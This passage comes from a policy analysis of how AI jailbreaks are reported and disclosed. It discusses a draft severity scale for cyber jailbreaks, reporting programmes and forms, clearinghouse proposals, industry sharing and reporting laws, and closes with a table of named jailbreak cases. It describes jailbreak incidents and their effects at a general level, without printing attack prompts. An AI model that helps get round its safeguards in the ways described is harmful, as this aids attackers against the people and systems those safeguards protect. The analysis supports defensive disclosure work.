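The public learned how the jailbreak worked before it was fixed. Anthropic described the general approach on 12 June, and within days Moussouris had described the researchers' requests in enough detail for anyone to try them. Publishing this so long before the new classifier went live would ordinarily have been risky, but Fable was offline, so nobody could use the description against it, and Anthropic maintained that other models would do the same work without any bypass. Unlike most software vendors, the provider of a hosted model can make early publication safe by withdrawing the product, though this also cuts off every honest user.

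Anthropic's account of 30 June resembles a software advisory more than either CERT/CC note on jailbreaks does. It names the product, describes the finding in general terms, compares it with what other models can do, and gives a success rate after the fix. It also mentions the downside for users but doesn't quantify it.

The episode may make future reports harder to handle. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan. But Anthropic has since promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic therefore has a strong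 reason to fix reported jailbreaks, but also a reason to want fewer reports.

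## The severity scale and open reporting programme that followed Fable 5

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was and had no agreed way to measure it. On 2 July 2026, the day after Fable 5 became available again, Anthropic published a first draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Around the same time, it opened a programme that lets anyone report Fable 5 jailbreaks.

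Anthropic said it wanted a common scale because developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. The draft scale covers only jailbreaks that help with computer attacks, so one that helps with a biological weapon gets no rating.

### The four axes

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points. The point ranges below come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026).

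| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Weaker models or existing tools can do as much | Work at the level of a human expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0–2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on several kinds of offensive task |
| Ease of weaponization | 0–2 | Needs a lot of skilled manual work | Works with a single prompt |
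| Discoverability | 0–2 | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scale measures capability gain against what an attacker already has, such as scanners, public exploit tools and other AI models. The score also depends on reliability. If a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws and only three are real, Anthropic would lower the score because the attacker needs enough skill to pick out the three.

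The axes also separate two kinds of expertise, skill in hacking (capability gain) and skill in prompting language models (ease of weaponization). A jailbreak that gave a veteran hacker a new capability but took days of careful prompting every time would rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) proposes a finer measure of how close an answer is to an attack. It assigns requests for proof-of-concept code to one of four levels, based on how much work would remain after a minimally adequate answer. Two requests about the same critical flaw can get different levels, because code that only confirms the flaw is further from an attack than code that takes over the machine.

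### How the scores combine

The total runs from 0 to 10 and determines the initial level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and easy to use.

Adding the points can produce an odd order, with the lower score going to the jailbreak an intelligence service would probably prefer. A jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools, but works on many tasks, takes a single prompt and is public, scores 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. One that gives experts an ability they can get nowhere else, but works on one flaw, takes painstaking prompting and stays confidential, scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4.

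The most important judgement on the scale is whether capability gain is 0 or 1. If the other axes have full marks, moving from 0 to 1 raises the total from 0 to 7. Anthropic and the government disagreed on this judgement in June. 新智元 concludes that Amazon's jailbreak would have been CJS-0, since weaker models could reproduce its results, and that Fable did not need to go offline. That follows if the answers in Amazon's report are the right thing to score. But the administration was worried about what else the technique might unlock, and the draft includes no test for that.

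The assessor can raise the initial level but can't lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it, without excluding others.

- One particular answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, so it partly corrects for the odd order that adding produces.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a much larger risk.
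- No fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because they take long-term work to fix. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak counts as more serious if it has no quick fix. Anthropic's position is easier to defend, because a provider that can't block a technique can still watch for accounts that use it, widen the safety margin or withdraw a feature, but only if it has received the report.

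### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. According to 新智元, the jailbreak is CJS-4 if an ordinary user finds it by accident and CJS-2 if it requires elaborate prompts from an expert. The third case is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

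The model does the same thing each time. The two 2021 levels probably differ because a technique that needs expert prompting is harder to find and repeat, which can lower the score by up to four points. The drop to zero is due entirely to what other tools can do.

The same comparison helps define what Fable should refuse. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It regards finding other flaws as low-risk, though many such requests still fall inside the safety margin. As competing models improve, a request can move into the low-risk category even if Fable hasn't changed. A flaw in one company's browser, by contrast, is just as serious when a rival's browser has one too.

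Anthropic's draft leaves open whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if it also needs a jailbreak. This matters a great deal for a technique like Inception, which worked on eight services. If jailbroken rivals count, each company could point to the others and score its own case zero. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests how easily a rival could then qualify. In its tests of four leading models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. The baseline should therefore include only what other models do when asked normally, along with open-weight models whose safeguards people have already removed.

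Mozilla's 0DIN programme treats shared jailbreaks in almost the opposite way. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also gives a score from 0 to 10, but 40% of it depends on the share of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak affects. A technique that works on all of them gets 4 points regardless of what it produces, while one that works on one vendor in five and one model in ten gets 0.65. None of Anthropic's axes measures this, although a jailbreak that works on every vendor's models is harder to fix because several companies have to act.

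### How publication changes the score

Because the scale counts discoverability, publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 1 for ease of weaponization. While a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, discoverability adds nothing and the total is 5. If the reporter posts the prompt, discoverability adds 2 and the total rises to 7. This is consistent with the software record, in which attacks multiplied after disclosure. The purpose of fixing a jailbreak before reporting it publicly is then to keep the score down until the fix is in place.

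The axis concerns how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, so announcing that a jailbreak exists should barely affect it. A developer could publish the date, the model and the CJS level while keeping the technique secret. For test results, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly distinguishes disclosures that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort needed to exploit it. It allows public reports to include system versions and broad attack categories. It also calls for decisions about release to consider whether a jailbreak transfers to other models and whether it can be patched.

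Anthropic's wording is flawed because it lets a technique score zero if its reporter stays silent, even when the technique is easy to find. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step for techniques that ordinary red-team effort would uncover, but an assessor could still give such a technique a zero if its finder had promised to keep quiet. That promise doesn't bind anyone else who finds the technique. When Anand reported the free-checkout bug, ten other people had already found it. Confidentiality should lower the score only when the technique is also hard to find.

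The axis could also penalise finders who cooperate. Anthropic proposes to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, so a finder who keeps quiet may get a slower fix than one who threatens to publish. The company could avoid this by recording two severity levels for each report, the current one and the one that would apply if the method became public. The second level would show how urgently the jailbreak needed a fix before the embargo ended.

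The draft also doesn't explain how to score a jailbreak after a fix. If a new classifier blocks it completely, publishing the prompt doesn't help attackers. But if a reworded version still works half the time, publishing the original makes that version easier to find. Deciding whether publication is safe therefore requires scoring the variants that still work.

### Comparison with CVSS

The CJS scale is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's capability axis suits jailbreaks much better than the CVSS categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, because it measures what an attacker can do that was impossible before.

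A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and normally stays the same even as attackers' tools improve. CVSS has optional measures for how mature the exploits are and for the user's own circumstances, but organisations often rely on the base score alone. Resilient Cyber argues that the base score is a poor guide to urgency because it doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. It cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no more than choosing them at random.

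Security teams have developed other tools to fill the gap. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. CISA has also stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS, and now uses a decision procedure based on more of the circumstances.

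The CJS axes leave out active exploitation too. Yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class of jailbreak was one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, and it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed such a case. Since exploitation affects how Anthropic responds, the scale should include it. This information may be easier to get than it is for software, because the provider of a hosted model can search its own records for a reported technique, while a browser maker can't see most attacks on its users.

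Resilient Cyber also wants ratings to reflect what the jailbroken model can reach. A customer service chatbot and an agent with control over a company's servers pose very different risks, even if the same prompt works on both. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) shows how a scale might capture this by grading an AI agent on the worst action it took, from doing only what the user asked up to sending data to an outsider and then deleting the evidence. Tests on simulated office tasks showed that a defence with no reported successful attacks still let the agent act outside its permitted area.

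Deployment context matters most for prompt injection, where the attacker is limited to the access the victim gave the agent. Someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account can often connect it to any tools they like. For those jailbreaks, Anthropic's focus on what the model can do is reasonable, and the deployment matters less than Resilient Cyber suggests.

Companies also use CVSS to prioritise thousands of flaws, while a developer may have only a few serious jailbreaks at once and can examine each one. The CJS level is therefore more useful as a threshold for deciding whether to delay a release or take a model offline. A mistake in one of these ratings can have far worse consequences than a mistake in the middle of a long repair list.

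### Who does the grading

One objection is that a developer would be rating its own failures. 新智元 points out that Anthropic writes the rules and has the most to gain from them, since the ratings could influence when a government withdraws a model and how many legitimate requests Anthropic's classifiers block. CVSS, by contrast, belongs to FIRST, an international association of security teams with more than 500 members.

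A low rating spares a company bad publicity and possibly the work of retraining a classifier. The floor rule doesn't prevent a low rating, because the developer can give low scores on the axes. But measuring jailbreaks against existing tools doesn't always favour Anthropic. A company whose model is no better than the free alternatives would get CJS-0 for every jailbreak, while the company with the most capable model faces the highest ratings.

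Publishing the criteria already lets an outside expert who sees the evidence work out a score and compare it with the company's. Moussouris did something close to this when she reviewed Amazon's report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would make it routine by letting finders appeal to an independent expert. Senior executives would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened. The cost would be low because only disputed cases would need a reviewer. The weakness is that the company could still ignore the result, although it couldn't do so secretly.

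Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the scale to an independent organisation. Its first choice is OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, which already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The founding members of that project include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. (Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member too.)

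The work has instead moved towards an industry body. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so it may be a successor to the July draft. Its backing by the Forum would make several developers more likely to adopt it, but the Forum's members make the models whose jailbreaks would be rated. It is unclear whether any company routinely uses either version yet. In September, OpenAI was still judging jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra by its own criteria.

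### The open programme for Fable 5

The reporting programme addresses several complaints about Anthropic's confidential bounties. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who described its terms in August 2026, anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Reports go through HackerOne. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

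These terms resemble coordinated disclosure for software much more than the biology bounties' terms do. If similar rules had applied when Kuszmar found Time Bandit, he would have had somewhere to report it and a way to publish it.

However, the terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them include no deadline. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy sets target dates for flaws the company finds in other people's software, but someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic has to negotiate the date. Anthropic could reasonably want more time when variants of a jailbreak keep working, but it could still commit to a date for publishing an outline.

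The programme pays nothing, unlike Anthropic's confidential bounties for weapons jailbreaks. Whether a finder can be paid or is free to publish depends on the subject of the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that, without well-paid reporting channels, some people might sell jailbreaks on the black market. An unpaid programme may still attract researchers who want public credit, since few software researchers in a survey cited by Householder and colleagues expected payment.

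Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to government pressure after the Fable shutdown, and want Anthropic to offer the same terms for chemical and biological jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks would need tighter limits on publishing the model's answers, but the freedom to warn other developers and publish an outline would carry over fairly easily.

There seem to be no public figures on how many reports the programme has received, how severe they were or how long the fixes took. By publishing each jailbreak's CJS level and the dates it was reported and fixed, Anthropic could show whether it fixes severe jailbreaks faster than minor ones, without revealing how any of them worked.

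## Proposals for one intake point serving all developers

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs a fix from each of them. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that works on four companies' chatbots, but she can find a reporting address for only one of the companies. That company retrains its classifier within ten days of her report and agrees that she can publish. She has followed the fix-before-report sequence for that company's chatbot, but her account is full disclosure for the other three, because the jailbreak still works on them and their developers learn about it at the same time as her readers.

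The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services with nearly the same wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. A member whose jailbreak fails on one chatbot will presumably try another, so one company's fix prevents little misuse if the same prompt works elsewhere.

Software vendors have a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but they can list the products that contain it. With a jailbreak, the only sure way to learn which models share the weakness is to try it on each one. A researcher who does so takes on the legal risk of testing several companies' products, and then has to report to each company separately, though some have no reporting channel.

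### One form, many recipients

A web form called FLARE-AI, short for "flaw reporting for AI", is meant to spare researchers some of this work. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated to some extent with other organisations. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53.

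A researcher whose jailbreak affected several companies had to describe it repeatedly in different formats. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. Recipients also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has published or is about to, because this affects how urgent a report is. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included this question.

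Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC. Researchers wanted a short form, but recipients wanted a lot of detail. Developers pointed out that "Claude", for example, covers several model families, versions and modes, which people can use through a website, their own programs or another company's product. To fix a flaw effectively, developers need to know which of these the finder used. None of the experts came from the makers of Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral, which are half of the services on CERT/CC's list for Inception.

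The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, since possessing or sending such material can be a crime. For a newly found jailbreak, usually only the second answer would be yes, and the next questions would be about malicious use. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory.

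The site turns the answers into a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on the models named. The user can download the report without sending it, or select recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators and have the site send it to each one selected. The site keeps no copy by default.

Reports could go to VINCE, the CERT/CC platform through which the finder of Time Bandit finally reached OpenAI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security incidents review each report and, if they think it warrants disclosure, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a vulnerability note or issue a CVE identifier, though CERT/CC issued no identifier for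 Time Bandit or Inception.

FLARE-AI came out in July 2026. Longpre and colleagues' evidence that people can use it comes from earlier sessions in which security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had already found. The researchers ran into ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, and the team corrected both. Longpre and colleagues did not test whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they leave that to future research. Shortly after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said the project was at an early stage and depended on companies choosing to engage.

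The form makes it much easier to tell eight companies about a jailbreak, but the companies still have to agree on what happens next. Each has its own publication terms and its own definition of severity, and nobody sets a common date unless the finder brings in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Some reports go out by email, so a copy for SpaceXAI might land in the same inbox from which Barton-Cooper got an automated reply. Some incident databases publish what they receive, so a finder who selects one along with the developers could accidentally make an unfixed jailbreak public.

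### A clearinghouse with one embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation as the coordinator. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade each one on a common severity scale written with input from the leading developers. Outside specialists would help judge whether the model's answers were really dangerous.

The clearinghouse would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. It could host examples of the jailbreak securely so all the companies could train their classifiers on them. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish with credit and would pay them a bounty from money the companies had contributed. It would also release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the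 fixes took.

In the Inception case, X would have heard on 6 March with the first group and had 50 days instead of 17. The shared examples could help even more. Peng and colleagues' classifier improved mainly because they generated many variants of each observed jailbreak, and a company that received those variants could skip that step. A small developer without its own safeguards team would probably gain the most.

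The proposal doesn't specify how long the embargo would last or how the clearinghouse would learn which companies a jailbreak affects. Presumably the clearinghouse's staff would try the jailbreak on each company's models. That usually breaks the terms of service, so they would need permission or a safe harbour.

Another open question is what to do when seven companies have a fix and the eighth doesn't. The narrower confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would help, because the eighth company could not delay publication of an outline after the set period. The published repair times would also show that it was late. But if the outline named both the class of technique and the model that was still vulnerable, a skilled attacker would know what to try and where. The first public report should probably leave out one of the two.

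Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed in 2024, deals more with what people can report than with who receives the reports. It adapts CVD to AI and replaces "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. A jailbreak counts as a flaw if the developer has written down what the model should refuse, whether or not that rule is a security policy. But a developer could argue that jailbreaks are not unexpected, since OpenAI, for example, says that every model probably has universal jailbreaks.

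Longpre, Ghosh and colleagues define a flaw as anything that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. FLARE-AI accepts every such flaw, which makes sense for a form that only forwards reports. A clearinghouse with a small staff would do better to accept only jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. Otherwise, a dangerous jailbreak might wait behind thousands of complaints about made-up answers.

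The British principles of September 2025 give advice to individual companies. They appeared in the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and according to Professional Security they draw on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice:

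- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Look for weaknesses internally, and deal with the first ones, before inviting outsiders.
- Make reports easy to track, reproduce and share, for example with unique identifiers.

The two agencies also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between models, and the clearinghouse is one answer. It would need the identifiers too, because eight companies can't easily compare fixes for a jailbreak that has no common name.

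### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Some companies already exchange jailbreaks. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the pilot's participants. They can share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as the methods of particular attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

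A company that receives a jailbreak this way may use it only for listed safety or security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or generating training data to close a known gap. It can't use a rival's jailbreak in its advertising. Without such a rule, few companies would tell a competitor about a weakness in their own model.

The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks. The May paper says the exchange has led to concrete improvements in safety and security. Neither document gives numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether members pass on a serious jailbreak within hours or send a batch every few months, a difference that is crucial for an embargo.

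The six companies run five of the eight services that CERT/CC listed for Inception. The developers of Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral are not among the six, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. The agreement is between companies, so a jailbreak found by an outside researcher reaches the other members only if one member passes it on. A clearinghouse could accept jailbreaks from anyone and notify companies outside the Forum.

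### Whether anyone has to tell the authorities

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that governments learn about a jailbreak at the same time as the companies do. The main laws mostly require a report only after something worse than a jailbreak has happened.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Does a jailbreak alone count? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary | No |
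| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | A serious incident, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024 | Attackers actively exploiting a vulnerability in a digital product, or a severe security incident | Probably not |
| California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025 | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk | No |
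| Anthropic's promise to the US government | A significant jailbreak | Yes |

The US order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities but does not mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches, "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry". It opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

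The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems and developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents that have led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm. A developer might have to report a jailbreak if someone used it to plan an attack that killed people, but would not have to if a tester got the same answers and harmed nobody.

The Cyber Resilience Act looks more promising because exploitation is enough to require a report, even if the harm is small. But the Act covers products with digital elements, which may not include a chatbot that people use only through a website. A regulator would also have to accept that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, and the CVE programme has not yet decided whether it counts as one for its own purposes.

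New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered critical failures of a model's technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if either gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have met that test. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

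That leaves the promise Anthropic made after the Fable 5 shutdown. It binds no other developer, and the government can enforce it only by threatening to bring back the export controls.

The Forum, whose members are the companies that would have to report, defends high reporting thresholds. It argues that near misses and early warnings belong in voluntary exchanges, because under broad legal duties the serious cases would get lost among minor ones. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. The argument is fair for the hundreds of jailbreaks that produce nothing dangerous, but weaker for a universal jailbreak that gets usable weapons instructions from a public model. Such cases should be rare enough not to overwhelm the authorities, and if companies only have to report after serious harm, the authorities will learn of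 the jailbreak too late to prevent that harm.

### More insiders, more chances of a leak

Telling more companies about a jailbreak raises the risk of a leak roughly in proportion to the number of people who know. To use invented figures, suppose ten people at each company see the prompt, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it before the fix. The chance of a leak is then about 1% with one company and nearly 8% with eight.

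Telling all eight companies about a jailbreak is worth the extra risk if it works on all of their services, because otherwise seven of them would have no chance to fix it before publication. There is little to gain from telling the other seven if it works on only one. The clearinghouse should therefore test a jailbreak on each company's models before notifying anyone, even though this takes a few days.

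A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also attract thieves. Moussouris made this objection to Gold Eagle in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), asking why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The problem is worse for jailbreaks because a stolen jailbreak is ready to use, while someone who steals a description of a software flaw still has to build an exploit. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by keeping no reports, but a coordinator has to store its open cases. It could at least delete the harmful answers as soon as a specialist had graded them.

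### Agreement and money

Writing a severity scale with every leading developer could take a long time. The CVE programme had still not published a position on AI identifiers after 14 months of work by its AI working group. Anthropic and its partners were quicker, publishing a first draft of their scale about three weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

The clearinghouse could start work before a grading scale exists. To notify companies, it needs to know only that a jailbreak works on their models and produces something dangerous. Bounties and published statistics depend on consistent grades, so they could come later.

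Staffing a single intake point may be harder than getting agreement on one. Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, the CERT/CC platform that also receives jailbreaks from FLARE-AI. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts for a programme of this size, and without more, reports could wait weeks or even months. A jailbreak could then sit in the queue for CERT/CC's whole 45-day embargo before any developer heard about it, and finders would go back to posting on social media.

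Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the companies pay for the bounties. If the companies also paid for the staff, one that disliked its published repair times could threaten to stop contributing. Fixed contributions over several years would weaken that threat. Government funding is also risky because it can be cut, as Cybersecurity Dive's report on the administration's deep cuts at CISA shows.

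Some critics oppose any state involvement. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) warns that state-run clearinghouses invite groupthink and capture by the companies they deal with. It prefers decentralised disclosure, led by the industry under widely accepted norms, and says this has lower coordination costs. This argument is reasonable for software, where most large vendors accept reports. It doesn't carry over easily to jailbreaks, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their disclosure programmes, and the norms a decentralised system depends on barely exist yet. The objection to state control is also weaker against the independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind.

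### Companies that refuse

No developer has to join any of these arrangements. *Gold Eagle*, from Moussouris's company Luta Security, makes a related point about software: a clearinghouse can coordinate only its own participants, and everyone else will carry on as before. The companies that stay out may also be the ones that most need the reports. FAR.AI's testers cheaply jailbroke Grok 4.5, for example, and its developer, SpaceXAI, does not belong to the Forum.

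A coordinator can still act when a company refuses to take part. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek and X about Inception without requiring membership in anything, and it published whether or not they answered. A company can't prevent publication by a finder who has signed no agreement with it.

The coordinator can safely publish only limited information about a developer that does nothing about a jailbreak. If it released the method to punish the developer, someone could use the jailbreak to harm other people. It could instead publish the date it notified the developer and whether the jailbreak still worked some weeks later.

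Those two facts might be enough to change a company's behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence, and they also expect legal and regulatory pressure to give companies a growing reason to take part. A company with no proper channel can plausibly claim that it never learned of a jailbreak. That claim would be hard to make if a clearinghouse had a dated record of the notice, and ignoring the report would then be riskier than fixing the problem.

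## Where the software sequence holds for jailbreaks and where it fails

No jailbreak case so far has a good public record of all three steps in the software sequence: private notice, fix and public report. The table compares the main cases. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were mainly ordinary software bugs, and the table includes them for comparison.

| Case | First to hear | Days to a fix | How well the fix held | Public account | Who could act on it |
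|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent bugs, 2025 | OpenAI | One business day | No reported failure | Outline | OpenAI |
| Time Bandit, 2025 | OpenAI, through CERT/CC | Unknown; note published on day 45 | Journalists could still use the jailbreak | Most of the method | OpenAI, rival developers, attackers |
| Inception, 2025 | At least seven companies, 17 to 50 days ahead | Unknown | No published test | General method | The companies, attackers |
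| Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, 2025 | xAI | Unknown; automated reply only | Unknown | Existence, ten months later | xAI, its customers |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | UK AISI could not verify it | Existence and severity | OpenAI, businesses using the model |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | UK AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks | Existence and severity | OpenAI, businesses using the model |
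| Amazon's report on Fable 5, 2026 | Probably Anthropic, then US officials | About 19, with the model offline | Blocked over 99% of the reported technique; variants unknown | General method, before the fix | Anthropic, US government |
| Pliny's claim about Fable 5, 2026 | Everyone at once | No fix announced | Anthropic denied that it needed one | Screenshots | Anthropic |

Only the ChatGPT Agent bugs had a repair that was both very fast and apparently complete. Amazon's is the only jailbreak with both a fix time and a success rate. Anthropic had an unusual reason to hurry, because a government order was keeping its product offline.

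The amount of detail made public depended little on whether the fix worked. CERT/CC described most of a jailbreak that still worked, and even fixed jailbreaks stay secret under the confidential bounties.

None of these cases includes a count of misuse before and after publication, so they can't show directly whether the sequence reduces harm. They do help show which of the conditions it depends on are met.

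### The five conditions on a hosted model

The sequence works for software because people can usually identify the flaw, a fix exists, the fix reaches users, few others know of the flaw in the meantime, and publication helps defenders more than attackers.

A fix to a hosted model reaches users more easily than almost any software patch, because the provider changes its classifier once for everybody. Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the developer can also restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what.

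A hosted fix also reveals less about the flaw than a software patch does, because nobody outside the company can read the new classifier. People who already have the jailbreak will notice when it stops working, but everyone else learns almost nothing. The provider can therefore fix the jailbreak quietly, and the finder can decide later what to publish. On this point, waiting for the fix makes more sense for jailbreaks than for software.

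Whether a good enough fix exists is less certain. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain that publishing software flaws often helps defenders because vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads easily. They contrast this with master-key systems. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness that let anyone with an ordinary key to a building work out the key that opened every door. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

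Jailbreaks fall between these two examples, because a retrained classifier stops most attempts but leaves the model's underlying weakness in place.

Identifying the flaw is possible but takes more work than for software. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) warned that applying the software process directly to machine learning raises particular difficulties. One is that a jailbreak may work in seven out of ten attempts before a fix and still work in two out of ten after it. The finder and the provider need to agree on a test for the fix, such as fewer than one success in 100 attempts across 50 reworded versions. Without an agreed test, it can be unclear what "mitigated" means, as it was for Time Bandit.

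The number of other people who know of a jailbreak varies greatly. Some jailbreaks stay on public websites for months, while others take experts hours to develop. No one seems to have calculated rediscovery rates for jailbreaks, as Herr and colleagues did for software. But the finder and the provider can shorten the embargo if the provider finds in its records that someone else is using the technique.

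Software disclosure depends on publication helping defenders, usually by prompting users to install a patch. A ChatGPT user who reads about a jailbreak has no patch to install, so an advisory has to be useful to someone other than the user.

### Who can use an advisory without a patch

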